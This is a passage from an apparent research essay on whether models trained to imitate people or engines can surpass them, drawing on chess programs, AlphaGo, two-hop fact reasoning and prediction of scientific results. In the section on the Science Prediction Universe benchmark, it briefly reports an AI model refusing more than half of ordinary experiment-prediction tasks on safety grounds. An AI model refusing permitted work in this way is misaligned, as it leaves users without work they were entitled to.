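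The gap between the columns also matters for ChessFormer, because the Maia programs anchored its ratings. If a program with a Lichess rating near 1500 plays people at a level closer to 1250, ChessFormer's ratings could be a couple of hundred points too high. The model capped at 1000 would still have passed its cap comfortably, but the model capped at 1300 might not have.

Maia's predictions also show that players share many mistakes. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues give an example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to the networks, players keep making until they reach a rating of around 1500, so a vote among players rated 1100 would choose it. A player writing on Lichess tested the different Maia networks and found that in most positions either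 all of them played the right move or all of them got it wrong.

### Imitating stronger players

The same Lichess experiment tested whether low temperature helps at a higher level. The team's own model, Allie, learned from 91 million human games, each labelled with the players' ratings, so it can imitate players of a chosen strength. Against people rated about 1100, Allie imitated players of that level at a temperature of 1 and performed at 1134, close to what Proposition 1 predicts for a good imitator.

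Against people rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it imitated players of that level at a temperature of 1. When it always played its most likely move, it performed at 2260. Lowering the temperature therefore added about 124 points, but Allie was still about 240 points below the players it was imitating.

A perfect imitator would have performed at about 2500 before any change of temperature, so most of the shortfall comes from imperfect imitation. The team found that Allie was limited mainly by the number of human games available, and that doubling the network's size made little difference to how well it predicted human moves. Nobody has shown that a better imitator of grandmasters could surpass them at low temperature, but these results don't rule it out. They do show that cancelling errors can't make up for a model's failure to learn what the players it imitates know.

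### Facts and language models

The same mechanism works for facts in text. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Natalie Abreu and colleagues built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them. When an expert did not know a fact, the researchers replaced one name in it with another of the same type, such as a wrong country. Each expert's errors were independent of the others'. The researchers trained GPT-2 on the experts' 10 million paragraphs, then asked it to complete the facts.

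With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to a typical question, and the other 80 scatter their answers over many wrong names, so the right answer usually gets the most votes. With only five experts, on average one would be right, and that single vote could easily tie with each of the wrong ones.

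The experiment shows that a language model can carry out such a vote, but the researchers designed the errors to be independent. They point out that people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on ordinary language, models with up to 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and lower temperatures improved their scores. But the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so it doesn't show that any model surpassed them.

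Recent studies of voting among language models give some idea of how much shared errors cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. On the main set of questions φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and by this formula no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent errors would have given about 94 percent. The corresponding figures for human annotators, across three sets of questions, were between four and six votes. People's errors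 were thus less alike than the models' errors, which is encouraging for a model that learns from many people, although theirs were not independent either.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the right answer.

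## Combining what different people know

The majority answer among writers is wrong when most of them share a mistake. A model can still answer correctly if the people who know the subject wrote most of the text about it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this skill selection. A model might also combine facts that no single writer knew all of, which the paper calls skill generalisation.

### When specialists write most of the text

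Experts write more about their own subject than other experts do, as lawyers do about law and cryptographers do about ciphers. A model that imitates whoever usually writes about a subject will therefore answer each question roughly as a specialist would. This breaks the assumption in Proposition 1 that every expert is equally likely to have made each choice.

Suppose two experts, a and b, wrote all the training text. For a question x, let g(a|x) be the probability that a text answering it came from a, and let rₓ(a) be the average reward that a's answers earn. By Theorem 2.1 of the paper, the model can outperform both experts only if

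E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E means the average over the test questions. In words, each expert must tend to write more about the questions that he or she answers better than the other.

For example, a test might have equal numbers of questions on law and cryptography. A lawyer gets 90 percent of the law questions and 40 percent of the cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer does the reverse, so both average 65 percent. The model's score at a temperature of 1 depends on who wrote the text.

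| Share of the text on each subject that its specialist wrote | Value of the expression | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 65% |
| 20% | −0.30 | 50% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer got 90 percent right in both subjects, the cryptographer got 50 percent, and the lawyer wrote 80 percent of everything, the expression would be 0.24, but the model would score only 82 percent, less than the lawyer. The model can beat both experts only if each is better than the other at something and writes enough about it.

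To test skill selection, the researchers again trained GPT-2 on their fictional facts, about 54,500 of them. They divided the facts into 5,000 fields and simulated experts who each knew 1 or 10 percent of them. An expert who knew a share s of a field wrote down each fact in that field with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts never wrote about fields they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, they wrote down a fifth of the facts they came across in such fields and got them wrong.

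GPT-2 answered almost every question correctly given enough experts who mostly kept to their fields, even when each knew only 1 percent of the facts. Its accuracy rose as α rose from 0.8 to 1. However, the simulated errors were random substitutions rather than misconceptions shared by many experts, so some of this success may come from errors cancelling out.

Skill selection fails on topics where the least knowledgeable people write the most. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples. When asked in 2023 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, GPT-4 listed them matter-of-factly, as an astrologer would.

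Even when skill selection works, it cannot meet the super-strong standard of beating the best person on each question, because the model's expected reward is still an average of the rewards its sources would earn. In the example, the lawyer and the cryptographer limit the model to 90 percent.

### Joining facts that nobody held together

Suppose one person knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither alone can say which award the film's writer won. Answering that question takes two facts, linked here by the writer, so it is called a two-hop question.

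For this experiment, the researchers used a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Each simulated expert knew one field and made no errors. The training text also included 80,000 two-hop questions with answers, all of which combined two facts from the same expert's field. Each test question needed facts from two fields.

| Method | Cross-field questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple co-occurrence statistics | 20% |
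| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the linking fact before answering | over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the individual facts, so its errors usually came from failing to combine them. Writing down the link between the facts helps because it splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could answer, and the problem becomes one of skill selection.

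Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples in training. The paper's explanation is that a model can either memorise the answer to each example or store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. If training favours the simpler solution, it should favour chaining once the examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the rule. But with 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the model still got two thirds of the cross-field questions wrong. Either the rule is hard to learn or the preference for simplicity is weak.

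### Interpolation, better priors and tacit knowledge

Cunningham describes three mechanisms that could meet the super-strong standard. One is interpolation, which means working out an answer from what several people observed. Suppose a field yields 15 tonnes with fertiliser and irrigation. One farmer gets 9 tonnes without fertiliser, a loss of 6, and another gets 11 without irrigation, a loss of 4. If the two effects simply add up, as they do in Cunningham's mathematical model, a program that learned from both farmers can predict the yield with neither: 15 − 6 − 4 = 5 tonnes. The prediction is wrong if the effects don't add up. Neither farmer could make it alone, but anyone who read both records could. The program's advantage is that it has learned from more records.

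Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s as evidence for better priors, meaning expectations that fit the world better than people's. In that research, simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgments than experts when there were only a few cues to weigh. These results show that a machine's way of extrapolating can beat an expert's, but the formulas were not language models.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot state. Many people can recognise a good summary they could not have written. Cunningham cites a model that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's judgments of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. Cunningham doubts that this was a fair comparison, since the judges had explicit criteria and the human writers had no clear incentive to meet them. Training on judgments also goes beyond imitation,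 because the model learns from how people rate answers as well as from the answers they write.

### Two-hop questions in real language models

A real model may answer a two-hop question without combining the two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model may have seen her name close to "United States" many times and answer from that association. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

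Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the single facts and mostly answered well when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer without writing it out, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included 450 sets of facts with the two-hop answers.

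Two changes helped. Llama 3 8B could join some pairs of facts without writing out any steps when both facts appeared in the same training document. It also answered about 20 percent of questions that combined an invented fact with a well-known one, such as who created the programming language Scala. The first result supports the sceptics, because the model joined facts more easily when people had already put them side by side.

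*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small transformer trained on artificial facts. The lower layers find the linking item, and the upper layers must use it to look up the second fact. The model could do this in new combinations only if that second fact had been the second step of some training example. Otherwise, its upper layers had only learned to output an answer that the lower layers had found. Passing the activations through the same layers twice let the model join facts much more reliably.

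Language models improve only slowly at this as they get larger. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that only models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half of some very simple two-hop questions right without writing out steps. Most others scored close to chance, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the large models' advantage.

Commercial models have improved more. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. Gemini also got 34 percent of the three-hop questions right. The two newer models did best when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which allowed extra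 computation before the answer. There is a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning, because Greenblatt could not switch its reasoning off.

Today's chatbots have trouble joining facts without writing out their steps, but they can write them out, so this doesn't firmly limit what they can answer. However, a two-hop question already identifies which facts to join, while a scientist has to notice that two facts belong together when nobody has asked about them.

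### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 171 neuroscientists. Each of the 200 test items paired the real abstract of a 2023 journal article with a copy whose main result had been changed, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The neuroscientists had to pick the real version. For the models, the researchers computed each version's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

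The models averaged 81.4 percent accuracy and the neuroscientists 63.4 percent. Among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, accuracy was 66.2 percent. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap. The models did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience articles that included neither the test items nor any preprints also beat the experts.

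The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the altered results, so they had been using the background and methods as well. This is some evidence that they combined information from many studies. The models and people also mostly found different items hard. The correlation in difficulty between them was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

This is one of the better examples of next-token prediction outperforming experts outside games, but it shows only that the model is "better than humans" in the weak sense. The experts' 63.4 percent is the average of individual answers. If their errors were independent and every question equally hard, a majority vote of eleven experts would be right about 82 percent of the time. The articles also report laboratory results, so a model that learns from them can outperform their writers without contradicting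 Proposition 1, as with Brahe's records of Mars.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did well on this test. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Sceptics could agree, but learning these patterns was enough to beat the average expert.

Choosing between two abstracts is easier than predicting a result without options to choose from. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some of which ask for a number or a written answer. The models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts scored about 20 percent. The experts were much better at judging when they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable,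 while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of how likely they said they were to be right. An earlier paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), found that models such as o3 did no better than chance at picking which of two AI research ideas would work better.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours. The models had to rank experiments by their measured outcomes, such as how much product each chemical reaction yielded. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average, 0.478, though it refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. The benchmark leaves out simple trends and favours tasks that are suitably difficult for GPT-6 Astra, so these scores probably understate how well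 the models would do on ordinary experiments.

The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. The models often relied on the same rules of thumb, such as that more of one thing means more of another. Such rules worked for some of the unpublished experiments but not others. Every model scored at least 0.89 on the electrical conductivity of a set of battery electrolytes, but none scored above 0.07 on the range of voltages that the same type of electrolyte could withstand. This is good evidence for the sceptics, since models that had combined the literature into something better than its common assumptions should not fail together. But twelve of the thirteen set-ups beat chance overall on the unpublished experiments, whose results they could not have read anywhere.

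### Discoveries from separate literatures

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a classic discovery made by combining existing findings. In 1986, Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thicker blood and clumping platelets. Another group reported that fish oil reduces both. Nobody had connected these findings, which together suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

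A machine can read far more papers than Swanson could, but co-occurrence statistics would not be enough to repeat his discovery reliably. The literature contains an enormous number of paths between concepts, and most of them are meaningless. The useful ones consist of evidence-backed claims that together suggest a plausible mechanism, and only an experiment can show whether the mechanism is real.

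AI systems now make proposals of this kind. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, a team of AI agents with different specialities, combined genetic, tissue and clinical evidence to propose a lung cancer treatment aimed at the protein B7-H3. The project's developers say its hypotheses still need testing. Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026) reports that another system, OpenScientist, proposed a mechanism linking the tau protein damage seen in Alzheimer's disease to changes in the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. OpenScientist also built a model that predicted survival from blood proteins in a group of patients whose data was not used to train it.

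*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientist systems, but that the evidence for the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. A few confirmed proposals mean little unless we know how many others failed. These systems also search databases and analyse data, so their successes do not show what a model can do with its training text alone.

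### Is recombination enough?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still reply, in line with Misra's argument about relativity, that the models only rearrange known ideas. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* does not contradict this, because the answers to its two-hop questions combine only facts that somebody already knew.

Every part of Swanson's hypothesis was already in print, but no one had put the parts together. A model that could reliably make such connections across all of medicine would be superhuman at a valuable task without inventing any new concepts. The limit on new concepts proposed in the reply is therefore a much weaker claim than the ceiling argument.

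To get better evidence on whether models make such connections, researchers could give a model a large body of literature without telling it which papers to connect, record every hypothesis it proposes, and test a random sample. They would also need to check that no document had already connected the facts, and compare the model's success rate with that of scientists working from the same papers.

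To refute Misra, a model trained only on text from before a conceptual change would have to arrive at the new concept without hints in the prompt, and use it to make correct predictions that the old theory could not. Models with an early cut-off, such as the one trained on text from before 1931, make this experiment possible in principle. For the result to count as evidence about imitation, the model would also have to succeed without rewards from experiments or automatic checkers. The new mathematical results by AI systems don't settle the matter because those systems were trained with such rewards.

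## Learning from a source that already plays better than humans

Cancelling people's errors and combining their facts both start from what people know, but a learner can also copy a source that is already better than people. In chess, that source can be the engine Stockfish, whose developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. A network can learn from an engine's examples by ordinary supervised learning, which means training on questions paired with their answers.

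### A network trained on Stockfish's judgments

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, ignoring which moves the players chose. Stockfish 16 then evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

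Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this to an estimated chance of winning:

win percentage = 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn gives 59 percent, and three pawns give 75 percent.

The researchers trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict these percentages. To play, a network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program makes the move with the highest estimate. The program doesn't examine the opponent's replies, so anything the network has learned about the consequences of a move has to be in its parameters.

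The largest network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counts only if every move is right. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

### Copying moves or learning what they are worth

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict. Suppose Stockfish estimates that White has a 62 percent chance of winning after a queen move, and 53 and 48 percent after two alternative pawn moves. A network that copies moves learns only that the queen move is best. A network that estimates the value of positions learns how good the current position is for White, and chooses a move by comparing the positions each move leads to. A network that estimates the value of moves gets all three percentages as separate examples.

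They tested this with 9-million-parameter networks. The ratings in the table are relative to the network that copies moves.

| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| The value of the position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| The value of each move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |

Valuing moves worked best mainly because each position supplies about 30 examples instead of one. With equal numbers of examples, it was no better than valuing positions, but copying was still about 250 points behind, probably because the best move alone doesn't show how good the alternatives were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying would largely catch up if the network learned the teacher's probabilities for all the moves.

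This is relevant to language models because predicting the next token in game records is a form of copying. A record shows the move someone played, but usually not how the other possible moves compared with it.

### Grandmaster strength in blitz

On Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people. By the Elo formula, it should score about 72 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster there. It is not superhuman in the strong sense, since the best human players are rated around 3000. Blitz also favors this kind of program, because people would play better with more time but the network's moves would stay the same.

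The program also had a little help from search. Checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five both count as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the network could not distinguish them, and the program sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions without finishing the game. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation matched, Stockfish therefore chose among them. A separate rule helped the program avoid immediate draws by repetition, which the network could not detect because its input was only the current position.

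Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2713. The network's 2895 rating does not show that it surpassed Stockfish, because that rating came from games against different opponents. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which the programs played one another.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
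|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network, no search | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela network, no search | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The figures for AlphaZero and Leela without search are for the networks that value positions. The student is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it should score about 9 points in 100 games between them.

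Chess masters who studied the network's games found that it often sacrificed pieces for a lasting attack. People struggled to find the right defence, but programs usually found it, and a single tactical blunder decided most of the network's losses to programs. Search prevents this sort of mistake by checking the opponent's possible replies, including captures. The smallest network was also much weaker in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions. Its rating against programs was 1539 there, compared with 2054 in standard chess.

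Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to judge each move, but a small network trained on these better judgments solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles, compared with 84.0 percent when trained on the original ones. At that size, then, the network's ability to learn from the judgments, rather than their quality, limited its play. Larger networks did better, but going from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 rating points, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap with Stockfish.

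### A language model and newer Leela networks

The same method works on an ordinary language model. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) further trained a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters on Ruoss and colleagues' positions. Each prompt included a description of the board, a list of the legal moves and an instruction to choose the best one, and the model learned to write Stockfish's choice. On positions it had not trained on, its agreement with Stockfish rose from 0.6 to 58 percent.

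Junkin and Nathanson estimate the model's rating at 2630, based on 1,000 games against each of 11 Stockfish levels. They describe this as stronger than about 90 percent of grandmasters but acknowledge that ratings against weakened engines are not equivalent to FIDE ratings. We also cannot compare 2630 with the 2299 from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament.

Junkin and Nathanson also trained a 50-million-parameter network of Karvonen's design on games in which full-strength Stockfish played White. Its estimated rating was about 2000. Karvonen's own model, which learned from human games, would rate near 1500 on the same scale, judging by its results against Stockfish's weakest setting. The comparison is rough, since their network trained on far more games and played only as White. Still, it suggests that much of the weakness of Karvonen's model came from the games it learned from rather than from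 predicting moves as such.

Leela's networks are even stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reported that Leela's latest networks solved more hard puzzles without search than Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. *Chessformer* rates a newer Leela network, with 191 million parameters, on the scale used in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. It reached 2374 by playing its most likely move and 2466 by evaluating each legal move, compared with 2299 for their largest network. Playing its most likely move also took less than a fiftieth of the computation their network used.

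This Leela network learned to predict moves and results from a fixed collection of games. An earlier Leela network had played these games against itself, examining 600 positions before each move. The new network learned how much of the search went to each possible move, not just which move was picked. It is strong when it simply plays the move it rates most likely. This fits Ruoss and colleagues' suspicion that copying works much better with this extra information, although improvements in the network's design may also explain some of its strength.

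### QUEEN

The language model QUEEN gets its chess knowledge from another network's activations. Bhaskar and colleagues built it by connecting a Leela network with 240 million parameters to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training. Extra layers let the language model use Leela's activations while it writes. QUEEN receives a position and writes an explanation that includes its chosen move.

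Training had three stages. The connection first learned to answer questions about the board, such as which piece stands on a square and which captures are possible, both in the current position and after several more moves. A program generated the correct answers. The model then learned to write explanations from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, after Stockfish had filtered out those that recommended illegal moves or serious mistakes. At this point its rating was 1782.

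The last stage was seven rounds of what Bhaskar and colleagues call search distillation. In each round the model named three promising moves in a position and analysed the position after each. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and the model trained on the result. It was thus trained to do in one analysis what had previously taken four. The ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. With only 32 games per rating, the drop in the fifth round could easily be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is too large to be chance.

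Stockfish helped the model achieve this gain. If all three of the model's moves were mistakes, Stockfish replaced the worst with its own best move. Stockfish also threw out merged explanations whose main line was worse than the model's original one, and supplied the numerical evaluations. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of these corrections.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the paper's rating for the Leela network alone as 2987, which is 290 points above QUEEN's 2697. With that gap, QUEEN should score about 16 points in 100 games against the Leela network. Novaknown also reports that removing the network from QUEEN lowers QUEEN's rating by 2,183 points, to 514.

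That subtraction mixes two stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the Leela network only from the early version rated 1782, and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. That version lost all 32 games, and 514 is the rating a player gets for losing them all. A version that kept the Leela network but skipped the questions about the board also got 514.

Results on 1,000 tactical puzzles are more informative. The early version's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9 percent of them. That figure fell to 9.7 percent without the Leela network and to 1.3 percent without the board questions. So the language model needed Leela's knowledge, but it also had to learn how to interpret it. Nobody put the version without Leela through the seven rounds, so we don't know how strong it would have become.

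QUEEN chose Leela's preferred move 46.2 percent of the time in positions with at least five nearly equal moves. This is weak evidence of independent judgment, because an imperfect copy of Leela would also disagree with it often when the choices are so close. QUEEN explains its moves less well than it chooses them. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly and gave its own 3.61.

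QUEEN is limited evidence about learning from text because its knowledge of chess came mostly from a network that had learned from self-play games, and Stockfish corrected its lessons. It does show that a language model can express much of another system's skill in words and moves.

### Has a student passed its teacher?

No one has shown any of these networks beating the engine it learned from. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", which is Stockfish. QUEEN did surpass one of its teachers, GPT-5.6-Sol, even by the lower of QUEEN's two ratings, the one from *CHSM8*. But by then it was learning from stronger teachers. In a variant that used no explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol, the model rose from 2115 to 2497 in three rounds.

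A model can sometimes play better than its source, although Junkin and Nathanson say that the oracle's skill is an upper bound on the model's. At a low temperature, ChessFormer outplayed the weak amateurs it learned from. A model trained on Stockfish might likewise average out the errors that Stockfish makes when it has only 50 milliseconds for a move. So far, these models' own errors have been much larger than any such gain.

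These results are evidence against the view that learning patterns from examples can produce only shallow play. The same method that produces amateur play when trained on amateur games can, with better examples, produce a model that beats most grandmasters at blitz. The results don't show that a model trained on grandmasters' choices would surpass grandmasters, because search and self-play had already produced the superhuman knowledge that these models learned. A sceptic can therefore drop the objection that such learning is shallow and keep the objection that it is limited by its source, which now applies only when the source is human.

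### Superhuman material in text

Some of a language model's training text also comes from sources that play better than humans. Games between chess engines, which Nardo gives as an example of text to predict, are the most direct counterpart to Stockfish's judgments. Most records of these games show only the moves, the least informative of the three targets. Some also print the engine's evaluation beside each move, and a model that learned to predict those numbers would be learning to evaluate positions.

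Instrument readings, such as the ammonia result in the hospital report, are better than human guesses because someone measured the answer. Stockfish can judge a chess position from the board and a few facts about earlier moves, but a patient's ammonia level may depend on facts that the report never mentions. No amount of such text would let a model predict every result, but the model could still learn which results are likely, and do so better than a doctor whose experience is limited to one hospital.

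Computed text has no missing facts of this kind, since a table of logarithms, the predicted times of high tide, or a program's printed output can follow exactly from information on the page. It is hard to predict because it can require a lot of computation, and the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token. Ruoss and colleagues' network approximated a great deal of search within such a limit, though its tactical blunders show that it lost some.

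Mathematical proofs that a computer has checked are free of logical errors, which no one can guarantee for ordinary writing. Correctness alone doesn't make them superhuman, because checking a mathematician's proof removes mistakes without adding any discovery. A proof found by a machine, however, may contain mathematics that no person knew.

All of this material is mixed with far more ordinary human writing. Every answer in Ruoss and colleagues' training data came from the same strong teacher, whereas a language model has to infer from the context what sort of source it is continuing. The mixture of subjects also matters. Ruoss and colleagues included each position only once. When they instead let common positions recur as often as they do in real games, the network spent much of its training on familiar openings, and the share of puzzles it solved fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent.

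Developers can produce superhuman answers for training instead of relying on those that existing text happens to contain. If a program already answers certain questions better than people do, developers can collect such questions from people and have the program answer them. Ruoss and colleagues did this for chess by taking positions from amateur games and having Stockfish judge the moves.

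## Search and self-play in chess and Go programs

A network that copies Stockfish can beat most people only because Stockfish already beats everyone, but the first superhuman programs had no stronger player to copy. Comparing Deep Blue, AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in that order shows roughly what search, human games and self-play each contributed.

### Deep Blue

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives several reasons for the computer's 1997 win over Kasparov, including a search engine on a single chip, a system that ran many searches in parallel, and a complex evaluation function, which is a formula for scoring a position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how such programs work. The formula adds up points for features that people choose, such as the pieces on the board,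 the pawn structure and the safety of the king, and most of the skill in programming goes into weighting these features and speeding up the search.

The search assumes that each side will pick its best move. Suppose White is considering moves A and B. After A, Black has two replies, which the formula scores at +1 and +3 for White. Black would choose the +1 reply, so A is worth +1. After B, the first reply the program examines scores −2. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −2. That is worse than A, so the program can drop B without examining Black's other replies. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, lets a program look further ahead in the same time.

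The scores are crude on their own, and programs of this kind rely on them only in quiet positions, where no captures or checks are pending. Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people and was no deeper than theirs, so its advantage over Kasparov must have come mainly from the number of continuations it could examine.

This approach did not work for Go. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. In Go, the figures are about 250 and 150. Go also lacks simple features like the value of a queen. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb for Go that worked well enough, so programs had to learn how to judge a position.

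### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Its policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, first learned to predict human moves from about 28 million positions. These came from games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS Go server, where 9 dan is the top amateur rank. The network predicted the human move in 57.0 percent of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program. Small gains in accuracy made a large difference to play. A network with 55.9 percent accuracy won 67 percent of its games against one with 55.4 percent.

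The researchers then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss. After a day, it won more than 80 percent of its games against the original.

They also trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on the human games, it memorised their results, with an error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore had the reinforcement-trained network play itself 30 million times and took one position from each game. After training on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on them and 0.234 on new ones. Self-play helped here simply because it could supply far more games than people had recorded.

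During a game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations one position at a time, mostly following the moves that look best so far. It judged each new position with the value network and with a rollout, a fast simulated game played to the end. The rollout moves came from a small, fast policy that had also learned from human games. The researchers rated versions of AlphaGo without some of these parts, on a scale where Fan Hui is rated 2908.

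| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-move network, no search | 1517 |
| Search with human-move network and value network | 2177 |
| Search with human-move network and rollouts | 2416 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, but a simpler policy | 2077 |
| Search with all three | 2890 |

The version with rollouts but no value network is the most informative about imitation, because it was trained only on human games. Search and rollouts added 899 points to the human-move network. The program had learned from human games which moves people make, but its search could also play the game to the end after a move and determine the winner under the rules.

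Even so, this version may not have surpassed the players it learned from. Silver and colleagues equate 230 rating points with roughly one amateur rank on KGS, and two programs ranked 6 dan there were rated 1888 and 1929 in their tournament. By that rough conversion, the human-move network alone played at about 4 dan, below the players it imitated. Search with rollouts raised it to about 8 dan, within those players' range. Adding the value network, which had learned from self-play, raised it almost to Fan Hui's level.

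AlphaGo ran on many machines for its match against Fan Hui and won 5–0, although it lost two of their five informal games, which were played with shorter time limits. A stronger version, now known as AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

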